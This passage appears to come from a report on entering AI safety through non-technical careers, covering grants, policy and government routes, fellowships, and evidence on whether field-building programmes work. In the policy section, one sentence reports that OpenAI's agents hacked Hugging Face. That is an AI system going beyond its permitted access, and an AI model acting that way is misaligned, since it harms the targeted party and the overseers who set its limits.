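Several organisations, including Successif, High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact, advise people who already have careers. 80,000 Hours also offers one-to-one advice. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, two Generator residents were running the Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals. BlueDot's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco, from 1 February to 26 March 2027, that covers flights, housing and food and aims to teach the context employers ask for. Gen Stream, a London pilot for early-career generalists, may be easier to reach for younger people in Britain and Europe, though its organisers warn that a cohort may not run.

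Todd thinks people can move into the field in a few months. He recommends a crash course in the main problems and organisations, then talking to as many people in the field as possible. He suggests asking them what they would do over the next three months to have the best chance of getting a particular job. He also advises applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. He has seen many people succeed this way, but says it isn't easy.

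Many newcomers hear that they should write publicly about AI safety. The web designer doubted this was a good use of time for someone who wants to run operations. An employer agreed and suggested showing success at the job itself, though a recruiter can't easily publish a hiring round.

Grants can cover living costs during a career change. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving handed its career transition programme to BlueDot on 4 September 2026. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, most grants are between $20,000 and $200,000, the application form takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of $63,000.

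Recipients must work on their transition full-time, so they can't keep even a part-time job. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already started, such as research, organising or achievements in another profession. It rarely pays for a master's degree or PhD, and it can't send money to India, China or 21 other countries.

For people who aren't ready to leave their jobs, BlueDot also gives grants of up to $20,000. The application form takes 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. These grants have averaged about $3,200, enough for a conference or a small project. Manifund reports that Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers transition grants of up to $500,000. Halcyon accepts applications only by email.

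### How much time there is

Whether a long transition makes sense depends on how soon AI could change the world. Todd described three scenarios in the interview with Qureshi. In the first, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI may follow by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automation of research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains and adding computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

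| | Research automated within a couple of years | Research automated in the early 2030s | A long plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Can help only in a junior role, perhaps before graduating | Has time to graduate and gain a few years' experience | Can try several fields and build skills slowly |
| Mid-career manager | Should apply now with existing skills | Could spend up to a year retraining | Can retrain fully or move in stages |
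| Senior official | Should use their present influence at once | Can make AI a larger part of their job | Has time to specialise or seek a more relevant post |

Todd compares students with people who are already established, and the manager's row applies his reasoning to someone in between. He thinks established people can focus on the fastest scenario because they have less to gain from further preparation. He thinks most young people should plan for a slightly slower scenario because they could become much more useful. Someone with ten years in government might achieve 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

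Suppose the true figure is 10. A student who spends ten years in government first can expect to do more good than by starting now if there is more than a 10% chance that the work will still matter by then. If work today is worth three times as much because fewer people are doing it, that chance has to be above 30%. Someone who is nearly sure of the first scenario should start now, and most other students can reasonably wait.

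Kairos estimates that its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR, now take five to nine months to have an impact. It used to estimate one to three years. It thinks the main reason for the change is that people feel more urgency, with some leaving university or well-paid jobs to start sooner. An average student can't count on being in that top tenth.

### Will AI do these jobs first?

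A newcomer could spend a year preparing for a job and find that AI now does it. Todd gives an example of how suddenly this could happen: if AI can do 0.5% of a job and its share grows eightfold every year, it does 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly all of it after three. He bases the eightfold rate on growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That growth may not translate directly into shares of a job, because an AI that can work unaided for a week may still be unable to resolve a conflict between two colleagues.

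Partial automation often creates jobs before it destroys them. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers an American bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. That number fell only after smartphones let customers avoid branches. Todd says radiologists are still in demand because they spend only about a third of their time analysing images.

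Something similar may be happening in AI safety operations. Kairos has automated much of its operations and screening because it receives so many applications, yet it grew from 3 staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. The work left for people may be more demanding, though. MATS concluded from its interviews with employers that automation is raising the bar for what a person has to contribute, which would make it harder to start with scheduling and spreadsheets.

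People usually expect AI to automate safety research sooner than management or field-building, but these jobs partly depend on each other. If AI agents replaced half of an organisation's researchers, it would have fewer people to hire, pay and find desks for, so some operations jobs would disappear even if no AI could do them.

### A year of retraining

Consider a manager who wants to leave her job and spend a year moving into AI safety. All the figures below are assumptions, including the chance of success, for which there are no good data:

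- She earns $140,000 a year and would go on earning it if she stayed.
- She has a 30% chance of finding an AI safety job by the end of the year. It would pay $125,000, the middle of the basic range that Kairos advertises for generalists.
- If she fails, she spends another three months finding a job like her old one, at her old salary.
- She looks five years ahead and ignores tax and inflation.

If she succeeds, she loses $140,000 in the first year and $15,000 in each of the next four, or $200,000. If she fails, she loses $140,000 plus three months' pay, or $175,000. Her expected loss is

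0.3 × $200,000 + 0.7 × $175,000 = $182,500.

In return, she can expect 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years of work on AI safety. The table compares this with some alternatives, including three months' unpaid leave from her present job, with an assumed 15% chance of success:

| Plan | Chance of a job | Expected cost to her | Expected years of AI safety work | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year off, no grant | 30% | $182,500 | 1.2 | $152,000 |
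| A year off, no grant | 10% | $177,500 | 0.4 | $444,000 |
| A year off, $63,000 grant | 30% | $119,500 | 1.2 | $100,000 |
| Three months' unpaid leave | 15% | $45,700 | 0.7 | $64,000 |

Unpaid leave halves her chance of success, but it is still the cheapest way to try because she loses much less if she fails. A grant helps her a lot, but it moves part of the cost to a funder who could have spent the money on something else.

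She could also stay in her job and donate the $182,500. That would pay someone else's salary of $125,000 a year for about a year and a half, slightly more than the 1.2 years of work she could expect to do herself. Retraining would be the better choice if her chance of success were above about 37%, or if she would be much better at the job than the person her donation would pay for. If AI made the job unnecessary after two years, her expected work would fall to 0.6 years.

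The manager's expected loss also depends on how good her fallback is. Davidson, an engineer and product leader with 18 years' experience, is trying to enter AI safety and would probably fall back on a software product role. If the manager had to take $20,000 a year less to return to her old field, her expected loss would rise from $182,500 to $235,000. Before she resigns, she should find out whether her employer would take her back.

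## What do policy and government careers contribute?

Policy work can have a wider effect than supporting a team of researchers, because a law can change how every large AI company behaves. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a policy career may be the best way to do good for someone suited to it. The federal government has authority over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. Politicians have little time to learn about AI, so they rely on trusted staff, some of them quite junior. Good ideas often fail because nobody in government works out the details.

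80,000 Hours illustrates the last point with the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, mostly aimed at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main danger. AI could change at least as fast as the drug trade did. The example also suggests that having capable people in government isn't enough, since many worked on those laws.

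People who start working on an issue only when it reaches the news may be too late to make much difference, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. For example, Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry.

### What each job can change

Legislative aides work either for one member of Congress, covering many subjects, or for a committee. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reports that no member of the House apparently employed anyone to work only on AI in October. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Committee staff usually know more about the technology than members' aides and do more of the drafting, and their committees decide whether a bill moves forward.

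An aide can sometimes change a politician's mind by explaining a basic fact. In one second-hand account, an influential policymaker came to favour restricting some openly released models after learning that people can modify a model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Aides can also have a bill ready before others see the need for it. Moran introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Irwin writes that no other bill would have forced the company to be open about the attack.

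Civil servants turn general laws into specific rules that companies can follow. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, they specify which AI chips American firms may not sell abroad, and to whom. Others test advanced models at a federal AI institute. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute spends about $15 million a year, and Britain spends roughly 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. At $200,000 a person, $15 million would pay for at most 75 people, so one good hire could matter a great deal.

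80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it takes so long to reach a senior one. Political appointees have more say over what an agency does, but they nearly always belong to the president's party and leave when the president does.

Think-tank analysts have no formal power. They develop proposals and try to get them to the right official at the right moment, and some later join a new administration and take their ideas with them. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, has said that if we judge think tanks by whether governments carry out their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time". Lobbyists take proposals like these to lawmakers, ask for specific changes and get voters to call in support.

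Lawyers draft rules that will survive a challenge in court. They also advise organisations on what the law allows. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer, partly because it couldn't quickly work out how much policy work a British charity may take on.

Standards negotiators settle details that legislators leave open. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of certain AI systems, and European standards bodies specify how. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a negotiator can turn a recommendation into a requirement of the standard by getting one word changed.

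### How California got its AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 is one of the first American laws aimed at the most advanced AI. In September 2024, before it passed, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator who had been a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, and asked a group of experts for advice. Two of the group's three leaders were computer scientists, and the third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was a former judge on the state's Supreme Court.

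Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Early versions dealt mainly with protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. In June, the experts recommended that AI companies be more open about their safety practices, and in July Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September, the legislature passed the bill after dropping a requirement for yearly independent audits that would have started in 2030. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

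People who don't do technical work helped shape the text at most of these stages. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California usually means helping to draft it and build support. The legislature's lawyers put proposals into statutory language, and committee staff analysed the bill for members, a task that often includes suggesting amendments. The published versions show what changed but not who asked for each change, so outsiders can't tell how much any one person influenced the text. 80,000 Hours thinks a capable hire can have an unusually large influence in a state government because state governments have fewer staff and less technical expertise.

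A year later, on 18 November 2026, Newsom released a plan that revived the idea of independent audits. It includes licensed independent evaluators with full access, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap how much computing power companies give to AI systems doing AI research. An aide who fought for audits in 2025 would have considered that September a failure, but might now be working on a stronger proposal.

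SB 53 may also influence practice outside California, because large companies often follow a big state's rules nationwide. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which also relies mainly on transparency. But Congress could override both laws, and in June 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws.

### Fellowships

Fellowships offer people who have never worked in government a way into policy work. The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that runs it, says that more than 80 fellows have taken up full-time posts since 2022. It planned to place another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far.

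Horizon's fellowship pays well for an entry route. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists 2027 base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors. Applicants need no policy experience, but the strongest know a good deal about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, even if self-taught. Horizon selects fellows using written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test.

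Fellows train online and part-time from January to March, find a host organisation with Horizon's help, and usually start in the summer. They can keep their current jobs until then. The manager considering a year without pay would risk far less by applying to Horizon first.

Horizon reports that it finds a place for nearly all its fellows and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. These figures cover only the people it selected. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier evaluation for donors, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but judged it too early to be confident about the effect on their careers.

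Other fellowships suit different people. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress, so a data scientist has a better chance there than an event manager. Its *Where They're Serving* page lists 15 people in the sixteenth group, in 2026. People who would rather do research can apply to GovAI, a research organisation whose Washington fellows spent June to August 2026 on supervised AI governance projects. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* describes their varied backgrounds. In Europe, the Talos Fellowship prepares people for careers in EU AI policy.

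In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek counts roughly 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish one each year. Most get plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. As with operations jobs, many people apply and few meet the bar.

### Who can take these jobs

Most federal jobs require American citizenship, and only citizens can get a security clearance. Clearance can take from months to more than a year, and past drug use or foreign ties can make it harder to get. Many think tanks hire non-citizens, and some congressional offices take permanent residents. The Horizon Fellowship requires the right to work in the United States, though individual host organizations may ask for more.

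Location also rules out many people. Horizon fellows must live in the Washington area, and most federal policy jobs require living there or visiting often. An American who can't move could look at state government, where jobs are also less competitive.

Party loyalty is a less obvious barrier. Congressional aides nearly always work for one party their whole careers, and even a past donation to a candidate can close off jobs with the other side, which is worth considering before giving to a campaign. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so an election can change which applicants are in demand.

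These routes can be slow relative to the AI timelines that draw people to them. Horizon stopped accepting applications for 2027 on 30 August 2026, so someone who decides today to apply will probably not start until 2028. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours argues that 2027 could be the last year when most people can make a difference. If she is right, a newcomer would do better to look for a state job or an advocacy group that can hire them within weeks. If the expert panel's later dates are right, spending two or three years working up from an internship in Congress would be worthwhile.

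### How government work can do harm

80,000 Hours warns that a government job carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance work. An official might reassure the public that AI risks are under control when they aren't, or hold back a technology that would have done a lot of good. Mistakes also last longer in government, because repealing a bad law can take years.

The danger is greatest in national security roles. Defence spending influences what AI companies build, so a careful official can press for safer systems. But 80,000 Hours writes that these roles "carry a real risk of doing harm", partly because a safety-minded employee can lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. That employee may also have no colleagues who share their concern for safety. Suppose an analyst makes a targeting system less likely to hit the wrong building. This probably saves lives if the army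 would have used the system anyway, but it may lead to more deaths if commanders would otherwise have judged the system too unreliable to use. A junior analyst will rarely know whether the army would have used the system without the improvement.

80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might do great damage, to get training, and to take on only what they can handle. This advice is sensible, but it isn't enough for the analyst to decide whether to take the job. It would help to decide before accepting what would be a reason to resign.

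### Donors who pay for government staff

80,000 Hours also warns against tying AI safety to one political camp, because opponents can then dismiss it more easily. Critics think AI policy fellowships have come close to doing this. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writes that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, and that a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that these fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

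A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies, and scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s.

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that former employees of AI companies can be among their sharpest critics.

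The dispute continued two years later in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest" for the AI field to put staff in Congress who might write the rules for that field. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

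By September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism, a movement that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, has identified with. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. The same month, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claims that groups linked to Moskovitz were running a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy.

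In 2023, critics complained that private donors' funding of government staff protected AI companies from regulation, while in 2026 other critics complained that it promoted regulation. Both groups can still object to private donors paying government staff, whatever the donors want.

Horizon's replies deal well with the charge that donors give fellows orders, but less well with influence through selection. A donor who thinks Congress should worry more about advanced AI can pay for more staff who know about it and let them work on whatever they like. A fellowship that people mostly hear about through AI safety groups will also attract applicants who share those groups' concerns, even if nobody screens for them. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI, but we can't infer from a few dissenters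 what most fellows think.

More varied funding would help. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 46% came through two organisations that pass on gifts from other donors, so the filings don't show who first gave that money. The best remedy would be for Congress to pay for its own experts. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that government needs this expertise permanently.

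### Evidence of effect

Proven cases of fellows changing policy are hard to find, though critics and supporters of the fellowships both assume it happens. The Washington Examiner points to Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text, so any work the fellow did on it had no direct effect that year.

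Zwetsloot's clearest example is a fellow who helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, which was useful but had nothing to do with AI. He expects most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people in government who can answer a policymaker's questions. He may be right, but that prediction would be very hard to disprove.

The alumni figures measure where people work, not what they achieve or what they would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 people complete a year at Horizon's middle level, each costing about $150,000 in pay and benefits, and 90 stay in policy. If 60 of them would have found policy jobs anyway, the programme spends $15 million to add 30 careers, or $500,000 each. If only 20 would have, it adds 70 careers at about $214,000 each. The 60 and 20 are invented, because no published study compares fellows with similar applicants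 who narrowly missed out. The calculation also ignores the value of the work fellows do during the year.

Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether work on legislation helped. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 led him to ask for the expert advice that helped shape SB 53, so the bill's supporters can call it a success. An opponent can reply that the fight turned much of the technology industry against regulation and that a modest bill would have passed sooner. Nobody can test what would have happened without the vetoed bill. Passing a law also doesn't prove that it reduces risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety plans, but that may not make them act more safely.

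We also know little about which policy staff are in short supply. About a quarter of the adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board list policy skills, but the most comprehensive public account of hiring needs that Zurek could find dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggest that employers most want experienced political operators and people who understand both policy and the technology. A lawyer or former legislative aide therefore probably has better prospects than a recent graduate with a general interest in AI, though the evidence is thin. Anyone considering the move will learn more from people who do these jobs, and 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual to need 20 to 30 conversations.

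## What does recruiting and training people for the field achieve?

The Horizon Fellowship selects from people who already want to work on technology policy. Before that, somebody has to interest people in AI risk and teach them enough to be useful. Field-building covers every step from a first meeting to a job, and non-specialists can do much of it.

The argument for making a career of recruiting and training people is that it multiplies one person's effort. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, an hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work, and most people with the right skills go into research or policy instead. Someone who recruits two equally able people adds more than they could by working alone. *Now what?*, a guide for new field-builders, compares this reasoning to a pyramid scheme, because if everyone recruits, nobody does the direct work. A recruiter's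 value depends on how many recruits do useful work they wouldn't have done otherwise, which is hard to find out.

### From first meeting to first job

People's first contact with the field is often unglamorous. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, students comparing career plans, and a president struggling with the slides. The organiser's job is to get people to attend and then notice who comes back. Kairos, which also runs the research programme SPAR, provides most of the support for university AI safety groups, so one good adviser there can affect dozens of campuses.

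The next step is usually a course. In 2022, BlueDot's course was a fixed reading list with a few open-ended discussion questions. It now has exercises before each session and planned activities during it. Someone who has taught in a school or run training for a company knows how to make that kind of change. Most of the remaining work is admissions, scheduling and finding discussion leaders.

Fellowships come later and cost far more per person. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. For summer 2026, an AI model removed applicants who clearly fell short, AI graders scored the rest, and mentors then ranked the people they wanted. The mentors are volunteers, and Ryan Kidd of MATS calls them the programme's main client. The job of MATS's non-research staff is therefore largely to make it easy for busy researchers to take on a junior colleague.

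At the hiring stage, field-builders write references, introduce candidates to employers and sometimes search for candidates themselves. 80,000 Hours has reported 15 placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

Few people go through every stage in order. Chris Clay looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 12% had done another fellowship first and 11% did another afterwards.

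### What happens to the people who take part

MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. "Work in AI safety" is a broad category, however. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* breaks down the outcomes for participants who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD, and 17% had not found work, though some of them will have found jobs since.

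Other programmes publish less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared participants with similar people who didn't take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, says 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.

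AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the programme most open about its weaknesses, and it published an outside assessment in full. Kidd suspects that it commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes lacked that incentive. He adds that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. The investigation may reassure Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't help applicants or smaller donors. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding.

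### Why the programmes' own effect is smaller

A programme that picks the most able and determined applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Three in ten MATS alumni told the programme they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have looked for another way into the field. Applicants can also be persistent. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before.

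BlueDot found something similar when it looked at 105 people who had gone from its 2022 course into AI safety. It believes most of one group of 20 among them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, although many said the course got them there sooner. If BlueDot is right about both groups, fewer than a fifth of the 105 are in the field because of the course.

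Even someone who would never have found a job without the programme may not add to the field, because an equally good candidate might have taken the same job. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about what had helped them and received 123 replies, probably from the more successful and engaged ones. They credited a stronger CV, new contacts and mentors' references, taken together, much more often than improved skills. A better CV helps one applicant beat another and saves employers time, since the fellowship has already done some of their screening, but it doesn't make the field larger.

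Kidd replies that the main aim of MATS is to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so the audit measures it against the wrong goal. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. A few alumni may also have had more effect than everyone else. For example, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and says it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". He is in a good position to judge, but like the surveyed alumni, he can't observe what he would have done otherwise.

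### What a comparison group would show

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed out. Suppose that 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. The programme has then raised a borderline applicant's chance of doing such work by about 20 percentage points, a quarter of the effect one might infer from the 80% figure alone.

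This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and some evidence suggests they would be. One senior researcher rated 60 junior ones early on and again later. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experts find it that hard to predict who will do best, the last person accepted and the first person rejected probably differ very little.

Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up most people's current jobs online. One obstacle is privacy, because applicants didn't agree to this use of their data. The other is sample size. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%, and about 290 for a difference between 80% and 70%. Only applicants who scored near the cutoff can be included, so several programmes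 would have to pool their data.

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good objected that a course for 15 people is really for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of borderline applicants would never measure the course's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Both points can be true. A funder could use the study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, a common decision, but not to learn whether Apollo Research would exist without such programs.

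The comparison would also have to allow for rejected applicants who join a different programme. If half of the people who narrowly miss MATS get similar training elsewhere, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants will look small even if training in general works very well.

Kidd had a stronger objection to another suggestion, that MATS should admit some applicants at random. He thinks AGI may be a few years away, so wasting a top mentor's time on a weaker fellow could do serious damage, and the results would take 6 to 18 months. But studying past applicants wouldn't affect admissions or take up mentors' time. If time is short, it matters more to find out soon whether tens of millions of dollars are going to the right programmes.

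### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

The Center for AI Safety has made the most ambitious attempt to calculate the value of field-building. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures programmes in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year equals 2,000 hours of work done now by an average research scientist at the peak of their career, on a topic as useful as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs meant to fool them). In the model, a year of a PhD student's work counts for a tenth as much, a professor's counts for ten times as much, and research on a topic the Center considers irrelevant counts for nothing.

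Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The programme's only effect is to move them from a useless topic to a useful one. The gain is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years,

or 58 per million dollars.

The full model adds differences in ability, the chance that people leave the field, and a discount for delay. It treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, because early work can shape a small field. At that rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Adding this discount alone to the simple example cuts the gain from 11.6 research years to about 0.6.

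These were the model's final results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day programme for high-school students (Atlas) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| The Center's own summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying an outstanding scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

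In the model, one scientist can produce 84 research years in a single year because the scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as average and to work on a topic ten times as useful. The figure includes a small reduction for delay and productivity.

To its credit, the Center published its code and gave its own discontinued course a poor score. But many of the inputs are guesses that staff made after brief thought, and they hadn't checked the Atlas figures with its main organisers. Switching between two plausible opinions about which research topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. In a companion model, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced 29,000 research years per million dollars, about 170 times as many as paying the outstanding scientist. A result like that is a reason to doubt the model, even though such an event may be a very good use of the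 money.

The models also measure only technical research, so a programme that trained excellent lobbyists or operations managers would score zero. They may be most useful for showing how timing matters. The higher the discount for delay, the better the student group does against the other student programmes, because it includes PhD students who will start work soon. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should therefore favour programmes for older participants, and has little reason to fund one for high school students.

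### A simpler calculation

A funder can learn a lot from a program's cost per participant, the share of participants who enter the field, and the share who would have entered anyway. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the cost of MATS at about $27,000 per scholar. Suppose a similar fellowship costs $30,000 per person and takes 100 people, for a total of $3 million. Suppose also that 80 of them enter AI safety, each newcomer stays for five years, and those who would have entered anyway start six months sooner because of the fellowship.

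| Of the 80, how many would have entered anyway | People added | Extra years of work from them | Extra years from earlier starts | Programme cost per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 400 | 0 | $7,500 |
| 40 | 40 | 200 | 20 | $13,600 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 30 | $23,100 |
| 75 | 5 | 25 | 37.5 | $48,000 |

A fellowship could truthfully advertise an 80% success rate in every row, yet the cost in the last row is more than six times the cost in the first. Most of the benefit in the last row comes from speed, as Kidd suggests. If half of the extra years replace work that someone equally good would have done, all the costs double.

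Alumni of training programmes also need funded jobs. If an employer can already choose between several excellent candidates, a funder would do more good by paying for another post than by training another applicant. Training is worth funding where good candidates are scarce. Zurek's review of hiring suggests that experienced managers, mentors and grantmakers are the scarcest, while most fellowship places go to junior researchers. A non-specialist who wants to build the field might therefore do more by helping experienced operators move into it than by running another research fellowship.

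### Did field-building help create the danger?

All of this assumes that having more people in the field is good. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium Magazine, that the movement has "only accelerated AI development". He has long been in the same circles as the people he criticises, and his account of the movement's history is specific.

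DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, was another early investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to start Anthropic, citing safety. According to Landau-Taylor, leaders of effective altruism invited AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences from 2015 to 2022, which helped supply the companies with some of their best researchers.

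He also says the movement was warned. In 2013 he asked two of its leaders whether telling people about powerful AI might inspire them to build it. Both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. He expects the movement to make the same mistake with governments. He thinks that if activists convince the US government that AI is the key to the future, it will develop AI for the military.

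Many people in AI safety accept part of this. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), experts in the field named mistakes that included supporting the leading AI companies and so contributing to the race between them.

But Landau-Taylor's history, like the fellowships' alumni figures, doesn't establish what would have happened otherwise. Somebody would probably have built these systems anyway. Academics invented neural networks and many of the methods for training them, and, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, a university could have afforded to train a language model less than a decade ago. Still, it might have happened several years later, and people who think it's worth working to delay AI by a few years can't dismiss having sped it up by that much.

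A reader who agreed with much of the essay argued that slowing AI down is still worthwhile because dangerous AI will probably cause smaller disasters before a fatal one, and slower progress leaves more time to learn from them. Another, replying to Landau-Taylor, doubted that there could be a single safety plan to judge, since more and more people are reacting to AI in their own ways. It is not yet clear whether Landau-Taylor's forecast about governments is right. California's transparency law and its suit against OpenAI show that worried officials can do something other than start a weapons programme, but his forecast was about the federal government.

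The charge about staff is easier to quantify. Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of the fellowship alumni he studied worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If 80% of alumni do useful safety work, each person in that 4.5% would have to do about 18 times as much harm as each safety worker does good to cancel out the benefit. That seems unlikely for an ordinary engineer but quite possible for a company founder, and Landau-Taylor's best examples are founders and investors.

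Safety research can also speed up AI development without anyone changing jobs. Kidd notes that people in the field still disagree seriously about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, a well-known technique, has been good or bad for safety. It makes models easier to control and better as products.

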